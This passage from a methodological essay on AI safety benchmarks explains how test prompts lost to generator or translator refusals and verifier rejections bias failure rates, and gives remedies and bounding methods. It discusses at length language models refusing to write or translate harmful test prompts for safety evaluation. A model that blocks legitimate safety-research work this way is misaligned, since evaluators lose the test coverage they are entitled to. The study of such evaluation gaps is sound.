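A benchmark that does judge danger gives a similar result for at least one model. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiagSafe, a set of 3,489 Chinese and English prompts, each with its own marking criteria. The paper compares three models with overall failure rates between 18.6% and 20.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on only 13.7% of the prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives, so removing that category would make it look less safe. The highest failure rate for the category among the three models was 18.8%, so removing it wouldn't make any of them look much safer.

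Losing less dangerous prompts can have the opposite effect. MiniMax-M3 failed on 27.3% of the intellectual property prompts, the highest rate among the three models and well above its own overall rate, so losing those prompts would make it look safer. An auditor who checked only the weapons categories for losses would miss this.

Something similar could happen with hate prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found that they protected racial and religious groups better than people with disabilities. The highest rate of unsafe responses for any group was 9%, from Airavata, a small Indian model, on prompts about mental disability. If a generator refuses prompts about religious groups more often than prompts about disability, the surviving prompts will concentrate on the group that target models protect least, and the models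 will look less safe.

### Evidence that losses can make models look safer

Missing prompts can also make a model look safer, and the clearest case is Grok-4.3's result on MedHarm. The benchmark has ten categories with 110 questions each, and Grok-4.3 gave unsafe responses to 8.7% of all the questions. It gave unsafe responses to 75.5% of the questions on chemical and biological weapons, which accounts for about 83 of its 96 failures. Without this category, its failure rate would be about 1.3%.

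Losing the weapons category would probably also make Grok-4.3 look safer than GPT-5.5 instead of less safe. GPT-5.5 failed on 4.1% of the questions, and weapons were not among its three weakest areas. GPT-5.3 failed on 0.2% of the questions and almost never on weapons, so its score would hardly change.

Li and colleagues' results include a weaker example. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 88% of the harmful prompts overall but only 50% of those about indiscriminate weapons, its lowest rate in any category, both with and without extended reasoning. These rates exclude blocked requests. Four of the ten weapons prompts were blocked, so the 50% is three refusals in six responses. The statistical margin on three out of six runs from about 12% to 88%, so the model may be weaker in this category, but six responses are too few to establish that.

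How those blocks are counted also affects the score. If a blocked request counts as a safe outcome for the user, Claude Opus 4.6's compliance rate on the weapons prompts is three of ten, or 30%. Leaving the blocked requests out raises the rate to three of six, or 50%, and makes the system as a whole look less safe. If the aim is to measure the model without its filter, the blocked requests are missing data, because nobody knows what the model would have written.

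The other models did not refuse weapons prompts especially often either. The 16 models' average refusal rate was 71% for weapons, compared with 79% for all categories together and 95% for violent crimes, though weapons and violent crimes are both extremely harmful. Perhaps some weapons questions look like ordinary chemistry or history, while a request for help attacking someone is easier to recognise, but ten prompts are too few to test this.

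Small categories are a common problem. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) had only four prompts out of 100 on chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and cautions against strong conclusions about that category. Auditors therefore have the least evidence about how a model behaves in categories that lose many prompts.

### One missing category, two directions

Deleting the weapons prompts from Li and colleagues' data shows how the same loss affects different models. GPT-4o refused all ten of them.

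| Compliance rate | With weapons prompts | Without weapons prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 of 200 (21.5%) | 43 of 190 (22.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 of 194 (11.9%) | 20 of 188 (10.6%) |

Without the weapons prompts, GPT-4o looks slightly less safe and Claude Opus 4.6 looks slightly safer, so the gap between them grows from 9.6 to 12.0 percentage points. These changes are small because weapons prompts made up only 5% of the set. The changes would be larger in a set divided equally among fewer categories.

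Broad categories can hide losses that matter. DiagSafe's radiological and nuclear prompts are a subcategory of its weapons category, and the three models with similar overall scores failed on between 11.6% and 26.0% of them. If a generator refused only these prompts, their absence would make the model with the 26.0% rate look safer than it is and the one with the 11.6% rate look less safe.

The way builders phrase the prompts also matters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better than its average on DiagSafe's weapons prompts, but weapons questions were among its three weakest areas on MedHarm, where the questions sound like plausible medical ones. The two benchmarks define their categories differently and use different judges, so phrasing isn't the only possible explanation. Either way, an auditor can't assume that a model's result on one set of weapons prompts also applies to the missing ones.

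### When the generator and the target refuse different prompts

If the generator and the target model refuse the same requests, every prompt lost to a refusal is one the target would have handled safely. Suppose both refuse the same 40 of 100 intended prompts, and the target fails on 10 of the other 60. Its true failure rate is 10%, but the published failure rate is 10 of 60, or 16.7%. Testing a model on prompts it wrote itself could therefore make it look less safe than it is.

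This is a simplification, because writing a harmful request and answering one are different tasks. For *The Safety Operator*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote requests about making weapons, and it may well have refused to answer them. A model could also refuse to write a prompt that it would answer if a user sent it in an innocent-looking context.

Models from the same family probably behave more alike than models from different families. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusals and unsafe responses were fairly stable across generations of Llama models and across generations of Qwen models. However, they had few generations to compare, and the differences between the two families were not statistically significant. On OR-Bench, a set designed mainly to catch unnecessary refusals, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of the harmful prompts and DeepSeek-R1-7B to 29.7%. If a generator behaved like Llama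 and refused to write those prompts, the test would miss many of DeepSeek-R1-7B's failures but almost none of Llama-3-8B's.

How often a model refuses harmless prompts is a poor predictor of how it handles harmful ones. Across the 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates (−0.03). Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe responses to 11.7% of harmful ones. So an auditor shouldn't assume that a target model would have refused the missing prompts just because it is generally cautious.

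Refusals also vary by topic. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, measured the share of four models' safe responses that contained typical refusal phrases. That share varied by both model and harm category. This doesn't show how often the models gave unsafe responses, but it is another reason to compare the generator and the target one category at a time.

Two models that started out the same can differ widely in safety after one is trained further. On MedHarm, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed on 1.6% of the questions, while Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a version with additional medical training, failed on 61.2%. Weapons were among the medical version's three weakest areas. A generator based on the original model might refuse to write many questions that the medical version would answer in full.

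The bias depends on how differently a model performs on the missing and the remaining prompts, so a weaker model doesn't necessarily mean a larger bias. A model that fails on 60% of prompts in every category has a measured failure rate of 60% whichever prompts are missing. The bias is largest when a model does well on the remaining topics and badly on the missing ones, as would happen with Grok-4.3 if the weapons prompts were missing.

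Language can also make the two models behave differently, since a generator may refuse a request in English that the target would answer in another language. Most of the models that Li, Huang and colleagues tested had slightly higher failure rates in Chinese than in English. Such small gaps may not change the direction of the bias for a well-supported language like Chinese, but they are weak evidence about Amharic or Yoruba.

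The target may also have access to information that changes its behaviour. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tested five small models that received documents along with each question. When the documents were relevant, harmful responses typically increased most for subjects such as radiological and chemical weapons, explosives and drugs. Biological weapons followed this pattern with only one model, but only five documents covered them. If a model can look things up, an auditor may be wrong to assume it would have refused the missing weapons prompts because it refuses them in ordinary chat.

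Finally, a provider's filter may apply to the generator but not the target. Li and colleagues found that the provider blocked 9.5% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro and to Grok 4.20, but none to the Meta and Qwen models, whose weights are public. If a filter prevents a generator from writing a prompt, a user could still send that prompt to an unfiltered target, which could answer it.

### Measures that can only fall

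A failure rate can rise or fall when prompts are missing, because both the failure count and the total number of prompts can shrink. The failure count can only fall or stay the same, since removing a prompt can't make the response to another one unsafe. Model A's count drops from 100 to 53, and Model B's stays at 40. As long as the judge's verdicts are correct, the count from the remaining prompts is therefore a minimum for the full plan.

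The same is true of total severity-weighted harm, which is the sum of all unsafe responses weighted by how serious each one is. Suppose an unsafe response about chemical weapons counts ten times as much as any other. Model A's total for the full plan is 40 + (60 × 10), or 640. Only 13 of its 60 chemical weapons failures remain in the measured set, so its measured total is 40 + (13 × 10), or 170. The missing prompts therefore reduce the total by 73%, but the ordinary failure rate by only 31%.

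This holds only for totals. A builder might instead divide the harm by the largest possible total, the score for failing every prompt. The missing prompts would then raise Model B's result from 40 ÷ 3,400 (1.2%) to 40 ÷ 1,800 (2.2%), making it again look less safe than it is.

Choosing the weights takes some judgment. Ma and colleagues scored the harmfulness of models' output from 0 to 1, and the scores varied widely by category. Grok-4.1-Fast scored 0.87 for helping people get around safety measures and 0.35 for copyright. GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 for financial scams and 0.47 for dehumanising text. Each score combined an automatic grade with head-to-head comparisons by a language model, and the two methods agreed only moderately (correlation 0.41). Measuring severity differently could therefore give quite different totals.

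Failure counts also grow with the size of the prompt set. A set with 10,000 prompts will usually produce more failures than one with 1,000, so counts from different sets aren't comparable. Within one set, the count still shows how many problems the test found, and a builder who reports it next to the failure rate makes it harder to mistake a shrinking prompt set for an improving model.

### Softened substitutes and cells read as zero

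When a generator substitutes milder prompts for the missing ones, the score changes but no cell is left empty. Suppose it fills the chemist's empty cell with 100 mild questions about chemical safety, and Model A responds unsafely to 2% of them. The set now has 640 prompts and 55 failures, so the published score is 8.6%. This is further from the true 14.3% than the 9.8% it would be if the cell were left empty, but the apparent retention rate improves from 77% to 91%.

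Substitutes lower a cell's failure rate because they count as prompts but produce few failures. If substitutes replace a randomly chosen share *s* of a cell's prompts, the cell's failure rate changes by *s* × (*g* − *y*), where *g* is the failure rate on the substitutes and *y* is the rate on the original prompts. If they replace every prompt in the chemist's cell (*s* = 1), its failure rate falls 38 points, from 40% to 2%.

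Dilution can accidentally make the score of a model like B more accurate. If Model B handles all the mild questions safely, its published score is 40 of 640, or 6.3%, which is closer to the true 5.7% than the earlier 7.4%. This happens only because Model B would have handled the chemist's real questions equally well.

However, a prompt that sounds milder isn't always easier for the target model. Li, Huang and colleagues embedded direct harmful requests in ordinary-looking writing tasks, keeping the harmful intent. Every model failed 1.9 to 8.4 times as often on these as on DiagSafe's basic set. A substitute prompt dilutes the cell if the request is less harmful, but it may raise the failure rate if only the wording is milder.

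Auditors and builders can also misread a cell that is still empty. No prompt ran in the chemist's cell, so a results table could correctly list "0 failures" for it. A reader may take that as good performance, and a program that replaces 0 ÷ 0 with 0 will include that zero in the average. Treating all 160 lost items as safe gives Model A a score of 53 of 700, or 7.6%, compared with 9.8% when they are left out.

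This mistake cannot make a model look less safe than it is. The score is too low by the share of intended items that were lost and would have drawn an unsafe response. For Model A, that share is 47 of 700, or 6.7 percentage points. The error is zero only if the model would have handled every lost item safely, as Model B would have, so its score of 5.7% is correct.

The same choice arises when a builder averages several benchmarks. The script behind *Safety for Whom?* averages whichever benchmark scores a model has, and the paper advises comparing only models with the same set of scores. Suppose a model fails on 5%, 10% and 30% of the prompts in three benchmarks, which averages to 15%. If the 30% result is missing, averaging the other two gives 7.5%, and counting the missing one as zero gives 5%. If the 5% result is missing instead, averaging the other two raises the average to 20%, but counting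 the missing one as zero still lowers it, to 13.3%.

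## Refilling the missing cells

The most direct way to learn how a target model handles the missing prompts is to write them again and run them. The builder should first check the log to see at which stage the prompts were lost, because fixing the wrong stage recovers nothing. Zhou and colleagues' translator never failed, for example, but their verifier removed most of the chemistry prompts, so a better translator would have left that cell with just as few prompts.

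The reason for the loss matters too. Three projects that drew prompts from HarmBench ended up without its copyright category, each for a different reason:

- Zhou and colleagues' verifier wrongly rejected most of the unchanged copyright originals, so a person could restore many prompts by reviewing the rejections.
- Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built prompts in 60 languages from sentence templates. They left copyright out because those requests depend on material outside the prompt, so somebody would have to write them by hand.
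- Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, compared how often models refuse in English and Somali, and dropped copyright as an intellectual property matter rather than a safety one. Nothing is missing there, because the plan never included it.

| Stage of the loss | Remedy | Main cost | New error it can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Domain experts | Scarce people, slow work | A style unlike the other prompts |
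| Writing | Other people, by hand | Staff time | Small cells, a narrow range of ideas |
| Writing | Neutral templates | Reviewing what fills the gaps | Near-copies |
| Writing | A generator from another provider | Checking every prompt | Softened substitutes |
| Writing | Authorised research access | Negotiation and legal terms | The developer may learn what the test contains |
| Translation | Conventional machine translation | Checking a sample | Lost tone, wrong technical terms |
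| Translation | Native-speaking translators | Pay and training | Differences between translators |
| Verification | Native speakers who review rejected items | Reviewers' time | Disagreement between reviewers |

### Writing the lost prompts

Domain experts suit cells that need technical knowledge, such as the chemist's. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of national security and public safety risks in English and Korean, relied on people. Specialists in testing models wrote 496 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request and a harmless one on a similar subject, and the team added 739 pairs from an earlier benchmark. Contributors could not use AI tools to write or evaluate prompts, so no generator could refuse to write one. The largest of the four domains is chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, with 389 of the 1,235 pairs. But the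 writers specialized in testing models, so a builder who wants realistic questions from a chemist still needs a chemist to write or review them.

Many cells can be refilled without a specialist. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) contains 299 questions that a child might ask a chatbot, with 49 or 50 in each of six categories, such as self-harm and substance use. Where possible, Khoo and colleagues adapted questions from the logs of chatbots used in schools. The larger log held 26,525 prompts. Using real logs reduces the risk that the set contains only what adults imagine children ask. But the cells are small, and with 50 prompts and a failure rate of 20%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points. The set also concentrates on innocent questions, so it is a weaker test of how a chatbot responds to a teenager who knows exactly what he is asking for.

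A neutral template is a harmlessly worded sentence with a gap, such as "Where can I buy [restricted item] without a licence?". The builder fills the gap from a reviewed list, which produces many prompts quickly. Neuwinger and colleagues turned 200 HarmBench prompts into a benchmark of 216,486, with up to 15 harmful variants of each original in each language.

Prompts from the same template aren't independent, so a full cell may contain less information than its count suggests. If each template supplies *m* of a cell's *n* prompts, the effective number is roughly

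*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* measures how alike the target model's results are within a template, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 100 prompts, five per template and a *ρ* of 0.5, the cell is worth about 33 independent prompts. Several fillings per template are still worthwhile. Neuwinger and colleagues found that testing only one would have missed roughly half of the templates that could get an unsafe response. The builder should publish the number of templates next to the number of prompts.

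A second generator is often the easiest option, since refusal rates differ so much between models. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul et al., 2025) used Mixtral-8x22B to adapt English safety data to other cultures, partly because it did not refuse harmful samples. Mixtral sometimes returned the text unchanged or changed it only superficially. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average, which is decent but leaves room for many weak ones. The builder therefore has to compare each new prompt with the plan, as with any softened substitute.

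If the original generator is best suited to writing the missing prompts, the builder can ask its developer for authorised research access instead of trying to get around the refusals. There is little published evidence on how often developers agree or how long it takes. The arrangement also needs some care if the developer's own models are among those being tested, because the developer could see the prompts in advance.

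### Replacing a translator that refuses

Conventional machine translation typically doesn't refuse to translate harmful prompts. Joshi and colleagues chose Google's service partly for this reason and partly because it did best in their internal comparison for their data and languages. However, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralis v0.1*, avoided machine translation for a safety benchmark covering six Asian countries because it can flatten tone and introduce critical errors. Their native-speaking translators adjusted idioms and levels of politeness, which in Korean can change how serious a request sounds.

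A builder who can't afford human translation of every prompt can have people check a sample. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports about 97% agreement when people reviewed 100 randomly chosen prompts that Google had translated. That is reassuring for the set as a whole but not for its rarest cells. If 5% of a set concerns weapons, a random sample of 100 will include only about five of those prompts, so the reviewer should sample each refilled cell separately.

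Some builders combine the two kinds of translator. Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, did this to make Hindi training data. A safety classifier first labelled each text safe or unsafe. Google's translation service translated the unsafe texts, about 5% of the data. The language model Llama-3.1-405B, whose translations an automatic judge generally rated higher, translated the rest.

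This hybrid pipeline reduces refusals but doesn't eliminate them, because harmful prompts that the classifier labels safe still go to the language model. If the classifier catches 90% of 1,000 harmful prompts and the language model refuses 20% of the harmful prompts it receives, the builder loses about 20 prompts, compared with 200 without the classifier. Those 20 come from the prompts that look most innocent, such as calm technical questions, so the language model may refuse fewer of them. The builder should still check for refusals and send those prompts to the conventional translator.

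The choice of translator can also affect whether a prompt passes the next check. Paul and colleagues ran each translator on the full data and kept only translations with top marks on all five quality measures. About 50% of the language model's translations passed, compared with 40% to 45% of Google's. The judge was itself a Llama model, so it may have favoured the Llama translator. In a hybrid pipeline with this filter, harmful prompts would probably be lost more often than harmless ones, even though no translator had refused them.

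A harm prompt set rarely needs the classifier because the builder already knows its prompts are harmful and can send them all, with any harmless counterparts, to the conventional translator.

### Reviewing what the verifier rejected

If the verifier caused the losses, the prompts or translations already exist and someone only has to read them. Native speakers should review a random sample of the rejected items from each affected cell, mixed with some accepted ones, without seeing the verifier's decisions. The accepted items show whether the reviewers are generally stricter or more lenient than the verifier.

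Dahir used the same remedy at a later stage. Claude Sonnet, which judged the target models' responses, declined to classify 34 out of 800. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, labelled all 34 by hand and recorded that a person had done so. Three of them (9%) complied with the harmful request, compared with 48 of the other 766 (6%). Leaving out the 34 would therefore have made little difference here, but nobody could have known that without reading them.

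Native speakers can disagree, so one reviewer may not be enough. Parrish and colleagues had three people rate each response. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the Korean raters was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. Reviewers can also be less sure about harmless prompts than harmful ones. When Neuwinger and colleagues ran a small check of 600 judgments, safety experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. A builder who uses harmless twins to measure a verifier's language ability should have people check the twins too.

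Automatic repairs can cause new losses. Joshi and colleagues translated each text back into English and kept it only if a classifier gave the original and the back-translation the same safety label. They note that an error in the back-translation can make the filter discard a good translation. The filter can also miss translations that soften the original, because the classifier may label both a detailed weapons question and a vague one as unsafe.

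### When each hazard has its own writer

Refilling often leaves one source with the easy cells and another with the dangerous ones. An apparent difference between hazards may then come from who wrote the prompts. In an invented example, a generator writes the fraud prompts and experts write the chemical weapons prompts. The target model fails on 10% of the fraud prompts and 25% of the weapons prompts. The gap may exist only because experts write harder prompts on any subject.

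To find out, both sources should write prompts for some of the same cells.

| | Generator's prompts | Experts' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10% | 18% |
| Privacy | 12% | 20% |
| Chemical weapons | none | 25% |

The source effect is the average difference in the shared cells:

½ × [(18 − 10) + (20 − 12)] = 8 percentage points

Among the experts' prompts alone, the gap between weapons and fraud is 7 points, so 8 of the original 15 points came from the change of writer. This comparison requires no assumption about how the generator would have written weapons prompts. Subtracting those 8 points from 25% gives an estimated failure rate of 17% on generator-written weapons prompts, but this estimate assumes that the source effect is the same for weapons as for fraud and privacy. The shared cells should therefore resemble the missing one as closely as possible.

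The overlap also has to be fairly large. With 100 prompts from each source in each shared cell, the 8-point estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 1 to 15 points. Giving both sources the same item descriptions usually makes the estimate more precise, because the two prompts in each pair then make the same request. Lee and colleagues did this with 670 requests that mention particular places or institutions. They produced each one in English and Korean, with American and Korean settings, to separate the effect of the language from that of the setting.

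Lee and colleagues' results also show how much a prompt's style can matter. Most of the models they tested gave less harmful output in Korean than in English, while an earlier project they discuss found that prompts adapted to Korea succeeded more often than direct translations. A language model wrote the earlier project's prompts, while experts adapted the ones Lee and colleagues used, though the two projects also differed in subjects and scoring. When Lee and colleagues removed the manipulative framing and asked directly, the gap between Korean and English shrank for closed models and reversed for open-source ones.

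In existing datasets, the source of the prompts often varies by cell. Parrish and colleagues used raters hired through outside companies to collect prompts in Singapore and India, and volunteer research teams in South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan and Bangladesh. The Korean and Taiwanese sets also include statements of intent ("I am going to…"), while the others contain only questions. *CREST* (2025) used different translation systems for different languages, such as Sarvam-Translate for the Indian languages and GPT-4.1 for other languages with little online text.

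*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) describes checks that can reduce this doubt. Automatic quality scores differed by about 0.06 between the best and worst of its six languages, much less than the safety results did. Native speakers also reviewed translations, and the averages barely changed when the material was translated back into English and judged again. But a language's average can hide a translator's poor work on one hazard, so the builder should calculate the scores for each cell and record the writer, translator and reviewer of every prompt.

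### What a translated prompt can leave out

A cell refilled by translation may meet its quota and still lack the content that distinguishes it from other cells. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) says that translated benchmarks "inherit the harm structure of their English source". For example, a question about packing an e-cigarette for a trip is unremarkable in most countries, but Parrish and colleagues include it because importing or using one is illegal in Singapore, Taiwan and India. An English set written for American users would have no such prompt to translate.

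To measure what translation misses, Neuwinger and colleagues compared translated prompts with localised ones, which used the same templates but named groups, institutions or events from the target culture. The localised prompts got unsafe responses less often from five of seven models on their HarmBench prompts, and from six of seven on prompts from another collection, WildGuardMix. With localisation, Gemma-4-31B's average rate of unsafe responses on the HarmBench prompts fell from 4.2% to 2.5%, though Apertus-8B's rose from 10.1% to 12.2%.

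Localised prompts are still useful despite their lower success rate, because they expose different failures from translated prompts. With the surrounding wording fixed, localised and translated prompts succeeded about equally often, but only 40% to 45% of the requests that succeeded in at least one form succeeded in both. About 45% of the rest succeeded only with the local reference. A test with translated prompts alone would therefore have missed roughly 25 of every 100 requests that got an unsafe response in at least one form.

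These figures depend on automatic judges, and the human check covered only 11 languages, with one or two people for each. Severity is also uncertain, because each localised prompt keeps the harm label of its English original even though naming a real extremist group could make the request more serious. Even so, the result supports asking local people to write at least part of a refilled language cell. Translated prompts are still useful for comparing languages, since they keep the request the same.

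### Which cells to refill first

When money is short, the builder can rank cells by multiplying their intended weight, the severity of the harm and the share of items lost. Weight comes first because a cell with very little weight can hardly change the overall score. The table applies this ranking to the chemical weapons cells from the nine-cell example and to an invented fraud cell that lost 60 of its 100 items.

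| Cell | Intended items | Share lost | Priority if weapons count 10 times | Priority if weapons count 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, adult chemist | 100 | 100% | 1,000 | 300 |
| Chemical weapons, untrained adult | 100 | 40% | 400 | 120 |
| Chemical weapons, 15-year-old | 100 | 20% | 200 | 60 |
| Fraud, untrained adult | 100 | 60% | 60 | 60 |

The chemist's cell comes first either way, but the order of the last two cells depends on the severity scale. Lee and colleagues use weights from 1 for generic information to 3 for details that enable immediate mass harm, and had Korean policy experts assign the levels. The builder should fix the scale before anyone sees the target models' results, so that nobody can choose the weights to suit a score.

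A small refill in each high-priority cell is usually a better use of money than a complete refill in one, because the first few prompts in an empty cell are the most informative. With a true failure rate of 40%, 25 prompts give a standard error of 9.8 percentage points, and another 75 only halve it. The advantage of small refills depends on the builder picking which lost items to replace at random, so that they can represent the rest in the score.

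### Cells to leave empty

Some cells should stay empty however high they rank, because filling them would be illegal or would spread dangerous knowledge. To judge the danger, the builder can ask whether a prompt would help someone cause serious harm even if no model answered it. A question that names a dangerous substance usually wouldn't, but one that includes most of a working procedure and asks for the last step would. The builder should leave such a question unwritten and mark its cell as excluded.

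If the prompts are safe to write but the responses could be dangerous, the builder can run the test privately. Dahir published the prompts, the code and the overall results, but kept the models' raw responses on a local machine. Before testing a weapons cell, the builder should decide who can see the responses.

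## Scoring and reporting when cells stay empty

Some planned prompts will still be missing after a builder has refilled what it can, and the builder has to publish a score anyway. In the nine-cell example, 160 of the 700 planned prompts are missing, and Model A gave unsafe responses to 53 of the remaining 540. Its true score on the full plan is 14.3%, but a real builder wouldn't know that. The methods for scoring the full plan differ mainly in how much they assume about the 160 missing results.

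### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious method assumes nothing about the missing results and calculates the score at both extremes. Model A's score for the full plan would be 53 of 700 (7.6%) if it had handled all 160 lost items safely, and 213 of 700 (30.4%) if it had failed on all of them. The true score must lie between these bounds, whatever caused the losses.

The distance between the bounds always equals the share of items lost, here 160 of 700, or 22.9 percentage points. More prompts from the same process wouldn't narrow it.

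Survey researchers can use the same calculation for people who don't respond. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply it to a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532 of them, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among those who chose between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump, with a margin of sampling error of 2.5 points. A pollster who knows nothing about the nonrespondents would have to estimate Trump's share as 50.1%, with a total margin of error of 49.3 points.

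Bounds that wide are useless, which is why the statistician William Cochran gave up on the idea in the 1950s, according to *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (Jiang and Ding, 2016). Prompt sets usually lose a much smaller share than polls do. If a builder loses 2% of its prompts, the bounds are only two points apart, and the builder hardly needs another method.

With heavier losses, the bounds may be too wide to rank two models. Model B failed on 40 of the same 540 prompts, so its bounds are 5.7% and 28.6%, a range that overlaps almost completely with Model A's.

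A builder who wants a single figure could report the midpoint of the interval, which is 19.0% for Model A. Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint for polls because it minimizes the largest possible error. For Model A, their formula gives a total margin of error of 11.5 points, or 11.4 without sampling error, so almost all of it comes from the missing prompts. But using the midpoint means guessing that the model would fail on half of the missing prompts, which is odd given that it failed on a tenth of the others.

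*Bounding MrP* (2026), a paper on estimating local public opinion without detailed census data, notes that such an interval has no natural centre and that one bound alone may be the right figure for some decisions. A company deciding whether to release a model might reasonably use the upper bound, while the lower bound is suited to reporting how many failures testing has already found.

The bounds also depend on the judge's verdicts being correct. If up to 10 of the 540 verdicts could be wrong in either direction, the bounds widen to 6.1% and 31.9%. Adding more automatic judges doesn't necessarily help. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that nothing can be inferred about the true rate from several language models' answers without some assumption that limits their errors, since the models may all make the same mistakes.

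### How a wrong label changes the bounds

A wrong label on an empty cell changes the bounds as well as the retention rate.

| Treatment of the three empty cells | Intended items | Lost items | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 700 | 160 | 7.6% | 30.4% |
| Two impossible cells counted as missing | 900 | 360 | 5.9% | 45.9% |
| Chemist's cell called impossible | 600 | 60 | 8.8% | 18.8% |

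Counting the impossible cells as missing widens the interval from 23 points to 40, and calling the chemist's cell impossible shrinks it to 10.

The narrow interval is correct for the 600 items it covers, but it no longer applies to the full plan. Model A's true score of 14.3% happens to fall inside it. If the model had failed on all of the chemist's prompts, its true score would be 160 of 700, or 22.9%, well outside the interval.

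### A method for tables with an empty row

*Bounding interventional queries from generalized incomplete contingency tables* (Lodato, Iyer and To, 2025) proposes a bounding method for tables with an entirely empty row. Each row is a combination of characteristics and each column is an outcome. If a row has no cases, the share of its cases with a given outcome is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The method first removes impossible combinations, then puts an unknown count in each cell of the empty row. It writes the quantity of interest as a formula containing those unknowns and finds the formula's smallest and largest possible values.

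Their worked example concerns obesity among younger and older people with good or bad eating habits. The data contain no younger people with good habits and no older people with bad ones. The question is how common obesity would be if everyone had good habits and the mix of ages stayed the same.

Without further assumptions, the obesity rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the unseen group of younger people with good habits could be large enough to outweigh everyone in the data. Lodato and colleagues therefore assume that the missing counts are much smaller than the observed ones, which lets them keep the age mix in the data. If the data cover 50 older people, 20 of them obese, and 50 younger people, the overall rate must be between 20% and 70%, depending on the rate among the younger people.

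This assumption makes sense when a combination is absent because it is rare or the sample is small. It doesn't suit a prompt set, because the builder decides how much each cell counts. The chemist's weapons cell was meant to hold 100 of the 700 items, and it is empty because of refusals rather than because the combination is rare.

The difference changes the bounds on Model A's failure rate with chemists, averaged over fraud and chemical weapons. The plan gives those two hazards equal weight. Model A fails on 10% of the chemist's fraud prompts, and its failure rate on the chemist's weapons prompts could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the bounds are 5% and 55%. Under the small-count assumption, the weights would come from the surviving prompts, of which 300 are about fraud and 140 about weapons, and the bounds would be 6.8% and 38.6%. If the model failed on 80% of the chemist's weapons prompts,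 its average rate under the plan would be 45%, above the second upper bound.

The small-count assumption removes the chemist's cell almost entirely from the overall score, which leaves the published 9.8%. Lodato and colleagues say their approach works whatever caused the data to be missing. That is true of the unrestricted version, but the narrower bounds depend on an assumption about how much is missing. The method also starts by deleting or filling in individual missing values, so it gives no bounds for the 60 items lost from cells that still have some prompts. A builder can solve both problems by setting the number of unknown results in each cell to the number of items lost from it, which gives the worst-case bounds again.

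The same paper mentions merging an empty row with a neighbouring one as another option. If a builder combined the two adult personas, the table would have no empty cells, and its "adult" weapons cell would contain 60 of 200 prompts. The total loss would be the same, but readers could no longer see that every chemist prompt had disappeared.

### Narrower bounds from limited assumptions

A builder may know enough to rule out the extremes. If it is confident that Model A would fail on between 5% and 50% of the lost items, then between 8 and 80 of them would be failures, and the bounds become 8.7% and 19.0%. Dominitz and Manski make the same kind of assumption about the poll. If between 30% and 70% of nonrespondents prefer Trump, the total margin of error falls from 49.3 points to 19.7. If nonrespondents are instead 0 to 10 points less likely than respondents to prefer him, his estimated share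 drops from above half to 49.5%, with a margin of 5.1 points.

The limits have to come from outside the surviving prompts, and plausible ones can be wrong. Grok-4.3 failed on 75.5% of the weapons questions in MedHarm, so a builder testing a similar model could publish bounds that exclude the true score even with a cap of 50%.

The reasons for the losses provide firmer grounds. Jiang and Ding studied missing test results in a survey of HIV in rural Malawi. Some people had refused or were in hospital, which may well be related to their HIV status. Other results were missing because people had moved away or survey staff had been careless, which Jiang and Ding considered unrelated to HIV status. Treating only this second group as missing at random cut the width of the bounds by more than half.

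Applied to one cell, their formula divides by the items that are left after taking out the harmless losses:

lower bound = unsafe responses ÷ (intended items − harmless losses)

upper bound = (unsafe responses + suspicious losses) ÷ (intended items − harmless losses)

Suppose the log shows that a broken template spoiled 30 of the untrained adult's 40 lost prompts and that the generator refused the other 10. The cell had 9 unsafe responses, so its failure rate is between 9 ÷ 70 and 19 ÷ 70, or 12.9% to 27.1%. Without the reasons for the losses, the range would be 9% to 49%. If a damaged file also explains all 20 of the 15-year-old's lost prompts, the range for the full plan narrows from 7.6%–30.4% to 8.3%–24.6%.

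Most of the remaining width comes from the chemist's 100 items, which the generator refused. The calculation also depends on classifying the reasons for missing items correctly. Jiang and Ding suggest repeating it with more and then fewer of the reasons counted as harmless. A builder could count "empty reply, cause unknown" as harmless in one run and not in the other, since it may be a safety block or a technical fault.

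Language models can also supply outside information. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses models' guesses about the missing outcomes to tighten worst-case bounds. In an experiment on partly simulated customer-service data, the intervals became about 89% narrower on average. A builder could ask a model to predict, from each lost item's description, whether the target would fail on it.

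Using a language model's guesses to correct for missing prompts would be risky when the prompts were lost to refusals. Such methods usually need guesses that are related to the outcome but have no separate connection with whether the item is missing. How dangerous an item sounds probably affects both the model's guess and whether the generator refuses it.

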